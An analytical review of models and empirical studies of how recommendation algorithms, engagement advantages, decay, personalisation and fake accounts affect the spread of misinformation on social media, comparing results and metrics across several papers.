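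If people decide only once whether to share, an average of 1.8 copies would mean that only about 57% of views count, and an $R$ of 0.9 would fall to about 0.5. The overlap is presumably smaller for a single post than for a hashtag that thousands of people use independently. Repetition may also persuade some people to share, since research cited by Luo and colleagues found that the chance of forwarding rises with repeated exposure before leveling off or falling. Overlap should restrain popular posts most, so in a network where false posts are close to the threshold, it would usually shrink their lead.

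The formula also gives every viewer the same probability of sharing. Gleeson and colleagues compared this assumption with a limited-attention model, in which the probability is inversely proportional to the number of accounts a user follows. Someone who follows 1,000 accounts is a tenth as likely to share a given post as someone who follows 100. The limited-attention model matched both Twitter datasets more closely.

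Limited attention can change $R$ a great deal, because a post is more likely to reach people who follow many accounts, and those people tend to have many followers. Suppose half of all users follow 100 accounts and have 100 followers, and the other half follow 1,000 and have 1,000 followers. The average user has 550 followers, but the average recipient of a post has 918. If every recipient shares the post with probability 0.1%, $R$ is 0.92. If the average probability is the same but follows the limited-attention rule, $R$ is 0.55. An engagement advantage of 1.5 raises $R$ to 1.38 in the first case, well above the threshold of 1, but only to 0.83 in the second.

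Luo and colleagues found that original posts are more likely to be forwarded than reshares, so the model also needs a separate average, $R_1$, for the first step. The mean size becomes $1+R_1/(1-R)$. With $R_1=2$ and $R=0.5$, accurate posts reach 5 users on average. Raising both numbers by half gives 13 users, 2.6 times as many, whereas the simple formula predicts a doubling.

Finally, posts get old. Truong and colleagues multiply a post's chance of selection by $e^{-0.4t^{0.4}}$, where $t$ is its time in the feed. The factor is 0.67 after one time step and 0.37 after ten. Li and colleagues added decay to their model because the unlimited growth it predicted above the threshold did not match real data. They let the infectivity of a tweet fall by about 1% a day. If each generation takes a day, the mean cascade size is

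$$S=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}R^n e^{-\alpha n(n+1)/2}$$

with $\alpha=0.01$. For accurate news with $R=0.6$, this gives 2.4 instead of 2.5. For false news with an advantage of 1.5, it gives 6.7 instead of 10, and with an advantage of 1.7 it gives about 15 instead of no limit. Even very slow decay removes the explosion, though false cascades are still about six times as large as accurate ones in the last case.

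## Comparing recommendation algorithms when false news starts ahead

In branching models, each share reaches about the same number of viewers. A recommendation algorithm makes that number vary by post, and if it ranks by engagement, the extra viewers go to posts that already have more engagement.

### How ranking turns a small lead into reach

Suppose a simulated network has 400 posts, 40 of them false, and shows each of 200 agents ten posts per step. If every post has the same score and the feed breaks ties at random, false posts get 10% of the exposure. Now suppose each false post starts with a score of 1.5 and each accurate post starts with 1.

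Some feeds show posts in proportion to their scores. The false posts have a combined score of 60 and the accurate ones 360, so false posts get 60/420 of the exposure, or 14.3%. With an advantage of 1.07, the false posts' combined score is 42.8 and their share is 10.6%.

Other feeds show the ten posts with the highest scores. All 40 false posts now outrank all 360 accurate ones, so false posts fill every slot. This happens whether the advantage is 1.5, 1.07 or 1.001, because only the order of the scores matters. In the first step, ten false posts reach all 200 agents and the other 390 posts reach nobody. Under the proportional feed, a false post would get about seven views in that step and an accurate one about five.

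The strict case is extreme because the posts differ only in their labels. Real posts also differ in age and popularity, and the size of the advantage then matters again, even for a strict top-ten list:

| Feed | No advantage | 1.07 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure proportional to score | 10% | 10.6% | 14.3% |
| Top ten, posts otherwise identical | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Top ten, new posts arriving and old ones decaying | 10% | 10% | 50% |
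| Top ten, scores also varying at random | 10% | 11.5% | 21% |

In the third row, ten new posts appear at every step, one of them false. Scores decay exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step, and users don't react to any posts. After four steps, a false post that started at 1.5 has a score of $1.5e^{-0.4}\approx1.006$, still just ahead of a new accurate post, so the list holds the five latest false posts and five new accurate ones. A false post that started at 1.07 falls behind after one step, so the list is the ten newest posts. In the fourth row, every score is multiplied by a random factor (lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale), which puts many accurate posts ahead of the average false one.

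Later in a run, the outcome depends on whether agents also respond more to false posts. This example uses the proportional feed, with each reaction adding 1 to a post's score and no decay. If agents are equally likely to react to any post they see, the chance that the next reaction goes to a false post equals the false posts' current share of the total score. That share therefore stays at 14.3% on average, however long the simulation runs.

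Now let all posts start at 1, but make agents $m$ times as likely to react to a false post. If $S_F$ and $S_T$ are the combined scores of the false and accurate posts, then on average

$$\frac{dS_F}{dS_T}=m\,\frac{S_F}{S_T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad S_F\propto S_T^{\,m}$$

When the accurate posts' combined score has grown tenfold, false posts have 11.5% of the exposure if $m$ is 1.07 and 26% if $m$ is 1.5. Under this feed, an advantage in response compounds, while a head start of the same size persists without growing.

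### A network of 200 agents

The model by Jakobsen and colleagues gives false news a head start of 1.5. The score also affects the agents' decisions, so the head start acts partly by making them more likely to respond to false news.

The network has 180 regular users, 14 bots and six influencers. Agents are more likely to follow others with similar preferences and have six followers on average, though influencers have about 20 times as many as regular users. The simulation starts with 400 posts, 10% of them false, and agents add more as it runs for 600 steps. At each step:

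1. The recommendation algorithm gives each agent ten posts, which join the posts shared by accounts the agent follows.
2. An active agent decides whether to share a post, based on its interest in the topic, its credibility and the post's current engagement (capped at 1.5).
3. If the agent shares the post, it goes to the agent's followers.
4. Engagement decays at a rate of 0.1 per step.

Every new false post starts at the cap of 1.5, so further reactions can't make agents more willing to share it. An accurate post starts at 1 and can climb to the same cap. False posts therefore lead by at most a factor of 1.5 in the sharing decision, and popular accurate posts can erase that lead. The lead returns with each new false post throughout the run.

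The paper is unclear about the second step. The text lists the agent's naivety, the table of components lists credibility in its place, and the limitations section describes engagement as depending only on topic similarity. Anyone rebuilding the model from the paper would have to choose between these versions.

Jakobsen and colleagues compared random, popularity-based and content-based feeds with the two kinds of collaborative filtering. User-based filtering finds similar users, and item-based filtering finds posts that attracted the same users, regardless of what the posts are about.

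They ran each feed five times on the same network and averaged the results.

### Three measures of spread

The infection rate is the share of agents who count as infected, meaning that they recently engaged with a false post:

$$\frac{N_{\text{infected}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

In this model, the misinformation ratio difference (MRD) is the share of recommendations that are false minus the share of all posts that are false. A positive value means that the algorithm over-represents misinformation. If 10% of posts are false, an MRD of 0.058 means that 15.8% of recommendations are false.

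The misinformation count is the average number of false posts recommended to each user. The full results are:

| Feed | Infection rate | MRD | Misinformation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity-based | 0.476 | 0.058 | 13.640 |
| Random | 0.405 | 0.002 | 11.985 |
| User-based filtering | 0.398 | 0.007 | 11.959 |
| Item-based filtering | 0.267 | −0.018 | 10.599 |
| Content-based filtering | 0.263 | −0.012 | 11.078 |

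The paper doesn't specify what its misinformation counts measure, so they are useful only for ranking the algorithms. They can't be counts per step, because each agent gets only ten recommendations per step. They can't be totals for the run either, because a random feed should give each agent about 600 false recommendations out of 6,000 over the 600 steps. They may count something narrower, such as distinct posts.

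### What the popularity result amounts to

The popularity-based feed did worst on all three measures. Its infection rate was 18% higher than the random feed's, and if the pool stayed at 10% false, its recommendations contained about 1.55 times as much misinformation. A head start of 1.5 under a proportional feed would produce about the same share of false recommendations (14.3%). Jakobsen and colleagues describe spikes in which misinformation becomes very popular for a short time, whereas the simplest strict ranking would keep the list full of false posts.

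Infection rates understate differences between feeds, because they ignore how many false posts an agent engages with. Suppose an uninfected agent has a chance $\lambda$ per step of engaging with a false post and then stays infected for the model's 40 steps. In the long run, the infected share is

$$I=\frac{40\lambda}{1+40\lambda}$$

A rate of 0.405 implies that $\lambda$ is 1.7%, and a rate of 0.476 implies 2.3%. The popularity-based feed would then make agents about a third more likely to engage with misinformation at each step, although the rate itself is only 18% higher. This estimate is rough because bots engage with misinformation far more than regular users do.

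Even with a random feed, the infection rate was 40%, because of the sharing rule, the bots and the large number of posts that agents see. Compared with the random feed, ranking by popularity raised the rate by seven percentage points and content-based filtering lowered it by 14.

Infection was more than a third lower with content-based filtering than with the random feed, although their shares of false recommendations were similar, at about 8.8% and 10.2%. Repetition might explain this. The agents' preferences and the posts' topics never change, so a content-based feed may show an agent much the same posts until better matches appear. If 10% of posts are false, about 35% of agents would have no false post in a fixed list of ten ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). A random feed draws a new list at every step, so practically every agent sees a false post within a few dozen steps. If repetition is the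 explanation, content-based filtering looks safer partly because the metric counts how many agents misinformation reaches, and a feed can score well by showing the same false posts to the same agents.

Some results in the table are too close to rank. Item-based and content-based filtering differ by 0.004 in infection rate, and user-based filtering and the random feed differ by 0.007. The averages have no margins of error and come from five runs on one network, so the order of such close results might reverse on another network.

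### Where the 1.5 comes from

Jakobsen and colleagues write that they set the proportions of bots, influencers, followers and misinformation according to "our own perception" of social media, because they found too little research on the real values.

Jakobsen and colleagues support the claim that misinformation is more engaging by citing a systematic review by Munusamy and colleagues of the psychological factors that lead people to create and spread fake news. Why some people share fake news is a different question from how much engagement it gets relative to accurate news, and Jakobsen and colleagues don't derive their value of 1.5 from the review or any other measurement.

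The engagement advantage of 1.5 lies within the range of 1.07 to 2 that studies of real platforms support. But that range describes how people respond to posts they see. In the model, the 1.5 also determines which posts the popularity-based feed shows people, so the assumption affects the results in two ways under that feed and in only one way under the random feed. The comparison between the two feeds is the paper's main evidence about popularity-based ranking.

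The paper reports no run in which all posts start with equal scores, so it is unclear how much of the seven-point gap comes from giving false posts a higher starting score. Bots also push false posts, and could give them a lead in engagement even if every post started at 1. Bots make up 7% of agents but supply about 15% of all activity, because they are active in 70% of steps on average, compared with 30% for regular users and 50% for influencers. Jakobsen and colleagues say they expected the popularity result, partly because misinformation is more engaging. They are also reassured that earlier studies using records of real users found the same.

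### Recorded tweets about COVID-19

Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, built a dataset from Twitter. They started with 476 tweets that fact-checkers had labelled false, then collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of the users who posted them and from a sample of those who retweeted them. They searched these tweets for 59,525 known false claims and counted the tweets that didn't match as neutral. The dataset covers 2,921 users and about a million items, and each user had shared between one and 15 false items.

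The researchers trained several algorithms on this record and counted the false items in each user's top ten recommendations, without simulating any sharing. They tested matrix factorisation and all the feeds in Jakobsen and colleagues' model except the content-based one. Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and item with a short list of numbers and recommends the items whose numbers best fit the user's.

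Because misinformation was rare in the full data, the researchers also made smaller datasets by sampling each user's history so that a set proportion of the sample, such as 20% or 50%, was false. The table shows the average share of false items in the top ten recommendations.

| Dataset | Random | Popularity-based | Matrix factorisation | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
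| Target of 20% false | 2.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| Target of 50% false | 13.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 23.5% | 11.2% |
| Target of 80% false | 75.7% | 100% | 99.5% | 76.6% | 62.7% |

In the three sampled datasets, popularity-based ranking filled every slot with misinformation, as strict ranking does in the example with 400 posts. This results from how the datasets were sampled. In the 50% dataset, a random recommender picks false items 13.1% of the time, so about 755 of the 5,761 items are false. These items receive half of the 10,084 interactions, or about 6.7 each, while the roughly 5,000 neutral items receive about one each, which gives the false items an engagement advantage of more than 6.

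That advantage arises mostly from how the researchers collected the data. They chose users because they had shared the same false tweets, so false items overlap between users. The neutral items come from a million tweets on all subjects, and after sampling, hardly any two users have one in common. Fernández and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that popular items are more likely to be false once every user has a minimum proportion of false ones.

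In the full data, the popularity-based feed recommended almost no misinformation in its top ten, although false items seem to have had more interactions on average than neutral ones. There were roughly a thousand false items and every user had shared at least one, which makes about two or more interactions per item, compared with 1.1 for the average item. But the ten most popular items were neutral. When the researchers extended the list to 20, the false share rose to 9.8%, or about two items. An average engagement ratio is therefore a poor guide to what strict ranking will recommend, and a modeller needs the whole distribution of interactions, especially its top.

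Fernández and colleagues also simulated a second round of recommendations on the 20% dataset, retraining the algorithms as if every user had accepted their first three recommendations. This is an extreme assumption, but the results show that feedback can worsen an algorithm that looks fairly safe after one round. When user-based filtering had made the first recommendations, the false share of its recommendations rose from 21.3% to 35.5%. When matrix factorisation had made them, 76.2% of the items that user-based filtering recommended in the second round were false, so an algorithm's results also depend on what other algorithms have already shown people.

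### Recorded shares and simulated diffusion

*Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination* (Pathak, Spezzano and Pera, 2023) used two other Twitter datasets and added a simulation of what happens after the recommendations. One dataset covers political stories checked by PolitiFact, and the other health stories rated by reviewers. The study included only users who had shared at least eight stories.

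| | PolitiFact | HealthStory |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,028 | 5,406 |
| False stories | 322 | 472 |
| Accurate stories | 220 | 1,218 |
| Shares of false stories | 11,442 | 29,726 |
| Shares of accurate stories | 8,823 | 90,398 |
| Shares per false story | 35.5 | 63.0 |
| Shares per accurate story | 40.1 | 74.2 |
| Engagement advantage | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last three rows follow from the others and show that false stories were at a slight disadvantage in both datasets. With these datasets, popularity-based ranking recommended less misinformation than user-based filtering, item-based filtering or matrix factorisation. The ratios describe the data the algorithms trained on, but they aren't estimates for Twitter as a whole because they cover only heavy sharers of a selected set of stories.

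Pathak and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the second stage of their study that popularity-based ranking is among the algorithms that spread misinformation most. For each false story, they assumed that every user whose top ten contained it had shared it, then simulated its spread from those users along follow links under three diffusion models. In the linear threshold model, a user shares the story once the proportion of followed accounts that have shared it exceeds the user's random threshold. In the independent cascade model, each followed account that shares the story gets one chance to persuade the user, with a probability of one divided by the number of accounts the user follows. The third model adds the user's past preferences and a small rate of spontaneous sharing to the threshold rule.

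The expected spread is the average percentage of users who have shared the story at the end, including the seeds:

| Algorithm | PolitiFact, linear threshold | PolitiFact, independent cascade | HealthStory, linear threshold | HealthStory, independent cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity-based | 52.4% | 73.3% | 28.0% | 46.0% |
| Network-based | 36.0% | 64.3% | 99% | 99% |
| Matrix factorisation | 14.9% | 56.3% | 1.9% | 40.8% |
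| User-based | 13.9% | 54.6% | 1.8% | 41.6% |
| Item-based | 12.0% | 52.4% | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| Content-based | 7.3% | 48.0% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

The network-based algorithm is a version of matrix factorisation that assumes people have tastes similar to those of the accounts they follow.

Much of this spread comes from seeding. The popularity-based feed produced an average of 417 seeds in the PolitiFact data, or 41% of users, and 1,437 in the HealthStory data, or 27%. Under the linear threshold model, diffusion therefore added about 12 percentage points in PolitiFact and one to two in HealthStory. Seeds account for almost all of the network-based algorithm's 99%, because it recommended the same stories to 5,256 of the 5,406 users.

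The popularity-based feed can recommend less misinformation in total but score so badly on spread because it gives nearly everyone the same list, so a false story that gets onto the list has hundreds of seeds. An algorithm that recommends more false stories, each to a few people, has a low expected spread per story. Both results are valid, but the first stage is the relevant one for the total amount of misinformation in people's feeds.

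The diffusion models also make sharing far too easy. Every seed shares the recommended story, while on real platforms only a few percent of views lead to any reaction. Under the independent cascade model, a user who follows only one account always shares everything that account shares. Users in the PolitiFact data follow about three others in the dataset on average, so this must happen fairly often. The resulting cascades cover half the network, whereas nearly all real cascades end within one generation.

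### Why the studies disagree about item-based filtering

Jakobsen and colleagues were surprised by how well item-based filtering performed, because Pathak and colleagues had found that it recommended more misinformation than a popularity-based feed. Fernández and colleagues found that item-based filtering was among the safest options.

Part of the disagreement is about what the metrics mean. Fernández and colleagues introduced MRD, and Pathak and colleagues adopted their version:

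$$\text{MRD}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(m_t^u-m_r^u\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $m_t^u$ is the false share of user $u$'s history and $m_r^u$ is the false share of the user's recommendations. A positive value here means that the algorithm recommends less misinformation than the user has shared. In Jakobsen and colleagues' version a positive value is bad, and the comparison is with the pool of posts. The misinformation count also differs. It is a proportion between 0 and 1 in the two earlier studies but a number above 10 in the later one.

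Pathak and colleagues' item-based filtering had an MRD close to zero and a misinformation count comparable to that of random recommendations, so it roughly reproduced the mixture it was given. In Jakobsen and colleagues' model, item-based filtering recommended about 8% false posts, compared with 10% for the random feed, so the two studies differ only slightly on this algorithm. Their rankings differ mostly because of the popularity-based feed, which did better than random in one study and worse in the other.

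Fernández and colleagues' data contain the same reversal. In the full data, item-based filtering recommended more misinformation than the popularity-based feed (1.3% against 0.2%), as in Pathak and colleagues' study. In the 20% dataset, it recommended far less (6.3% against 100%), as in Jakobsen and colleagues' model. The two comparisons used the same algorithms and users and differed only in how popular false items were relative to neutral ones.

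The arithmetic of item-based filtering probably adds to the effect. The usual measure, cosine similarity, which Pathak and colleagues used, divides the number of users who engaged with both posts by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. Suppose an agent engaged with post A, which has an audience of four. Posts B and C each share two users with A, but B has an audience of 100 and C has an audience of four. The similarity to A is $2/\sqrt{4\times100}=0.1$ for B and $2/\sqrt{4\times4}=0.5$ for C. The formula favours the less popular post, so it works against whichever kind of post is more popular, false or accurate.

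User-based filtering gives some indirect support for this account. It has no such correction for the popularity of the posts it recommends, and Fernández and colleagues found that it behaves more like a popularity-based feed as it draws on more neighbours. In their 20% dataset, its false share rose from 4.8% with ten neighbours to 24.2% with 100. The number of neighbours made little difference to item-based filtering.

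Other explanations fit less well. Software probably doesn't explain why the results of Jakobsen and colleagues conflict with those of Pathak and colleagues, since both used the LensKit library for collaborative filtering, though their settings may differ. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that item-based filtering learns over time to tell high-quality from low-quality content. But the algorithm uses only data on who engaged with what, so it could learn about quality only if careful and careless users consistently engaged with different posts. User-based filtering would have the same data, and it did no better than the random feed. Jakobsen and colleagues also point to feedback, which the earlier studies mostly lacked. In the only second-round test by Fernández and colleagues, feedback increased the misinformation that user-based filtering recommended, and they didn't test item-based filtering.

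In *Misinformation in video recommendations*, Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024) trained a range of algorithms on 15,070 YouTube videos about conspiracy theories, of which only 1.3% promoted misinformation, 2.6% debunked it and the rest were neutral. Software agents, not human viewers, generated the viewing histories for an audit of the site. The researchers scored promoting videos 1, debunking videos −1 and neutral videos 0, and averaged the scores of the recommended videos. Item-based filtering was among the best, with a score below −0.15. A baseline that recommends the most popular videos did significantly better than some forms of matrix factorisation.

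Item-based filtering's score of −0.15 shows that it recommended many debunking videos, but it may also have recommended many promoting ones. A list with 15% debunking videos and no promoting ones gets this score, and so does a list with 30% debunking and 15% promoting. People who watch one kind may well be shown the other, since both deal with the same conspiracy theories, and only separate counts would show whether this happened.

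## Models that do not assume an advantage for falsehood

Jakobsen and colleagues gave false posts an advantage, so we can't learn from their simulation what popularity-based ranking would do without one. Several other models don't assume this advantage. In some of them, the ranking still favours misinformation because of who reacts to posts or how users are connected. In others, it has little effect or raises the average quality of what people see.

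### When the most active users are the most mistaken

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform that ranks news items by popularity. Some quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, has a true value $\theta$. Every item reports a value $y$, every user starts with a belief $x$, and both are normally distributed around $\theta$. Misinformation is a matter of degree, defined as the average distance between $\theta$ and the values reported by the items people click on.

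Users arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. The user sees the ranked list but can tell only which side of the debate each item is on.
2. The user clicks on one item. Items near the top have a better chance, and most users lean towards their own side.
3. After reading it, the user may highlight the item, which means liking or sharing it, but only if its value is within half a standard deviation of the user's own belief.
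4. The item gains one point of popularity for the click and another $\eta$ points for a highlight, and the platform reorders the list.

Nobody in this model likes falsehood. But Germano and colleagues assume that people with more extreme beliefs are more likely to highlight things. In the simplest version of their formula, with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of users' beliefs, the probability that a user is the highlighting kind is

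$$p_A(x)=1-e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

This is zero for a user whose belief is exactly right, 39% for a user one standard deviation away, and 86% for a user two standard deviations away.

The table applies the formula to an accurate item and a distorted one, for users who ignore sides when they click. Popularity is the number of points per 100 clicks.

| Item | Users who agree closely enough | Highlights per 100 clicks | Popularity, $\eta=0$ | Popularity, $\eta=10$ | Popularity, $\eta=100$ |
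|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the true value | 38% | 1.5 | 100 | 115 | 249 |
| One standard deviation away | 24% | 8.4 | 100 | 184 | 942 |

More people agree with the accurate item, but they rarely highlight anything. If the platform counts only clicks, the two items do equally well. As $\eta$ rises, the distorted item moves up the list, more people click on it, and some of them highlight it in turn. Germano and colleagues call the result "crowding out the truth". In their simulations, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased average misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6.

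The result reverses if beliefs have no bearing on how often people highlight. If a fifth of all users are the type who highlight, the accurate item gets 7.7 highlights per 100 clicks and the distorted one 4.8, so a heavier weight on highlights moves accurate items up and reduces misinformation. Whether the ranking rule increases or reduces misinformation therefore depends on which users are most active. Germano and colleagues expect it to increase misinformation mainly in politics. They cite data on over 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the ideological extremes did much of the sharing of political news but not of sports or entertainment.

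Engagement rises with $\eta$ in both cases, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to set the weight high regardless of the effect on accuracy. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each highlight, which would lower the weight they prefer.

This model produces an engagement advantage without assuming one. The distorted item in the table gets 5.7 times as many highlights per click as the accurate one, far above the 1.07 to 2 times supported by real data. The formula therefore probably makes extreme users too active, or moderate users too passive, to be used without calibration.

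The model also assumes that the truth, $\theta$, lies in the middle of opinion. Beliefs vary evenly around it, and the line between the two sides runs through or near it, so anyone with an extreme belief is wrong. On a question where one camp is right, its most committed members might push accurate items up the list. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the dividing line is far from the truth. The model makes mistaken people more active rather than false items more attractive, but the effect is much the same.

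Anyone rebuilding the model should also check how strongly position affects clicks, because the paper's text and formula differ. According to the text, an item one place higher is $\beta$ times as likely to get a click, with $\beta$ between 1 and 2. In the published formula, it is $\beta^{1/M}$ times as likely, for a list of $M$ items. With 20 items and $\beta=1.5$, a click becomes about 2% more likely per place under the formula and 50% more likely under the text. The working-paper version, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), *Ranking for Engagement*, has the steeper formula but the same simulated averages, so those averages may come from that formula.

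### Surveys around Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began giving reshares and reactions much more weight relative to clicks, a change it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". Germano and colleagues treat this as a real-world increase in $\eta$ and look for its effects in surveys from Italy and the United States.

The Italian data cover 26,558 interviews between June 2017 and June 2018. The researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the change. Before it, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, the likelihood of doing so increased by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points among internet users relative to the others, depending on the control variables. This difference appeared only from the third month.

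In the American data, the probability of calling oneself very liberal or very conservative, which was 19% beforehand, rose by 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points more among Facebook users than among people who used other social media. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

The researchers also measured affective polarisation in Italy, meaning how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards others. It rose by 0.067, or about 0.12 standard deviations (the standard deviation was 0.57). The paper's text gives 0.9 standard deviations, which seems to be a mistake.

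None of these surveys measured misinformation. They support the part of the theory about extremism, but linking extremism to false beliefs requires assuming that extreme people are wrong. Facebook's change also made feeds more personalised. In the model, giving each side its own ranking raises polarisation and engagement but hardly affects misinformation, because each group swaps items that are wrong in one direction for items that are equally wrong in the other. The survey results could therefore be real without showing whether misinformation increased.

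The estimates also have the usual identification problems. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so internet use serves as a proxy for it. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. Excluding the interviews from January to March makes the estimates larger, if anything, but the campaign could have had lasting effects on people who followed it online.

In contrast, experiments on Facebook before the 2020 US election gave some users a chronological feed and removed reshares from the feeds of others. Both changes altered what people saw, but neither significantly changed their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short, and that changing the feeds of a small fraction of users doesn't show what happens when everybody's feed changes. The second point is a good one because users in a cascade affect one another, so neither the experiments nor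 the models settle the question.

### Why a platform might keep opponents apart

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, put falsehood at a disadvantage. Their users are rational and don't want to be caught spreading it. When an article arrives, a user shares it, ignores it or dislikes it. The payoff from sharing is

$$U=u\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{true}}-c\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{false}}+\kappa S-dD$$

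where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the article is truthful and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{false}}$ is the reverse. $S$ is the number of the user's connections who reshare the article and $D$ is the number who dislike it. Users don't know whether the article is true. They know how reliable it looks and which side it supports, and they work out the probability of its being true with Bayes' rule, which makes them more trusting of articles that agree with them.

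Other things being equal, less reliable articles spread less in this model. To reconcile this with the finding by Vosoughi and colleagues that false claims spread further, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that unreliable articles are often more sensational, which raises $\kappa$, the reward for each reshare. As in the outrage explanation, the advantage comes from a trait that false articles tend to have.

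The platform then decides which users can pass the article to one another, and its only aim is to maximise the fraction who share it. One of the paper's examples has $N$ users in two equal groups. Right-wing users think there is a 75% chance that the right-wing position on some question is correct, and left-wing users think there is a 25% chance. An article supports the right-wing position. It has a one-in-three chance of being truthful, in which case it supports the correct side, while a false article supports either side with equal probability. A right-wing user works out the chance that it is true as

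$$\frac{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}\approx 43\%$$

and a left-wing user gets 20%. (The paper also describes this article as equally likely to be true or false, but its result requires the one-in-three figure.)

With $u=c=1$ and $\kappa=d=1/(2N)$, sharing is worth $2(0.43)-1\approx-0.14$ to a right-wing user before anyone reacts. If everyone is connected and the right-wing users share, about $N/2$ people reshare the article and about $N/2$ dislike it. These reactions cancel out, so sharing still isn't worthwhile and the article doesn't spread. If the platform shows the article only to right-wing users, there are about $N/2$ reshares and no dislikes, which adds 0.25. Sharing is now worth about 0.11, so all the right-wing users, half of the network, share an article that is probably false.

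For reliable articles, the fear of criticism matters less, and the platform does best by connecting everyone. It separates the two sides when an article's reliability falls below a threshold. This threshold rises when society is more polarised or the article more divisive, so more articles end up in closed groups.

The platform's response can also undo a countermeasure. Suppose a regulator removes 40% of false articles. Users correctly conclude that the remaining articles are more trustworthy, and left-wing users become willing to share too, provided that everyone else does. The platform now does best by connecting everyone. Before the intervention, every false article of this kind reached half of the users. Now 60% of them reach all users, so average reach, counting the removed articles, rises from 50% to 60% of users. In a simulation with a fixed feed, the same policy would cut misinformation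 by 40%.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that separating the two sides helps misinformation, while Germano and colleagues find that personalisation makes no difference. The results differ because criticism restrains sharing only in the first model. The model by Germano and colleagues has no dislikes, so a user loses nothing when an opponent sees a bad post. Which model is closer to reality depends on how much people care about being called out, which probably varies between platforms that use real names and those that use pseudonyms.

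The assumptions about the platform are very strong. It identifies everyone's ideology and designs a separate network for each article, and its users know how it does so. I would not read the result as a prediction of how far misinformation spreads on any real platform. However, most of the simulations discussed so far can't produce this effect at all, because their agents can only share or ignore posts.

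### Fake accounts and limited attention

Researchers at Indiana University have another explanation for the success of poor content, which is that people see only a few posts and fake accounts supply some of them. In the model by Lou and colleagues, ordinary agents prefer higher-quality posts, so the network should favour them. Fake accounts weaken this tendency by taking up space in people's feeds. Lou and colleagues found that getting enough people to follow the fake accounts mattered more than making the accounts' posts attractive, and that targeting random users did more damage than targeting well-connected ones.

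Truong and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a network built from real accounts. Infiltration, meaning getting ordinary users to follow fake accounts, was the tactic most likely to make low-quality posts go viral. Flooding the network with appealing posts worsened the harm.

A short calculation suggests why infiltration is so powerful. Suppose fake accounts supply a fraction $g$ of the posts in people's feeds, all of them misinformation. Ordinary users supply the rest. With probability $\rho$ they reshare a random post from their feed, and otherwise they write an accurate post of their own. If $s$ is the fraction of misinformation in feeds, then

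$$s=g+(1-g)\rho s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{g}{1-(1-g)\rho}$$

Users in this calculation have no preference for misinformation. With $g=5\%$ and $\rho=0.5$, misinformation still makes up 9.5% of feeds, almost twice the share that the fake accounts put there. With $\rho=0.9$, it makes up 34%.

An engagement advantage that makes users 1.5 times as likely to pick a false post as an accurate one when they reshare raises the share of misinformation from 9.5% to about 15%. Without that advantage, doubling the fake accounts' share of the feed to 10% raises the share of misinformation to 18%. Both changes have a much larger effect in a network where people mostly reshare. At $\rho=0.9$, an advantage of only 1.07 raises the share of misinformation from 34% to 44%.

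If a simulation with fake accounts reproduces the amount of misinformation that people see on a real platform, that is weak evidence for the engagement advantage the modeller chose, because a smaller advantage and more successful infiltration could give the same total. Data on who first posted the misinformation would help to separate the two effects.

In 2019, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues retracted their 2017 paper, *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, after finding errors in the analyses behind two of its figures. They had concluded that their model, fitted to real data, made low-quality posts just as likely to go viral as high-quality ones. This would have meant that information overload alone could erase the advantage of quality, without fake accounts or a taste for falsehood. The corrected results no longer supported that conclusion, so the paper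 does not justify ignoring quality in a model.

### The same ranking rule on four kinds of network

Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, compared a chronological feed with a popularity-based one on four artificial networks:

- On the Reddit-like network, users see posts from groups that they have joined.
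- On the Facebook-like network, posts travel between friends, groups and pages.
- On the Twitter-like network, users see posts from accounts that they follow.
- On the TikTok-like network, every post can reach every user.

Each simulation had 10,000 agents and ran for 10,000 steps, with one random agent active per step. The active agent writes a new post with probability 0.45. Otherwise, it may look through its ten-post feed and reshare one. Post quality ranges from −1 to 1, and an agent reshares only posts whose quality exceeds its personal threshold. The popularity-based feed favours the posts with the most reshares.

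The researchers ran every combination ten times. The table gives the average quality of the posts that agents saw, counting each post once per viewer, and the percentage of posts that at least one agent saw.

| Network | Quality, chronological | Quality, popularity-based | Posts seen, chronological | Posts seen, popularity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
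| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

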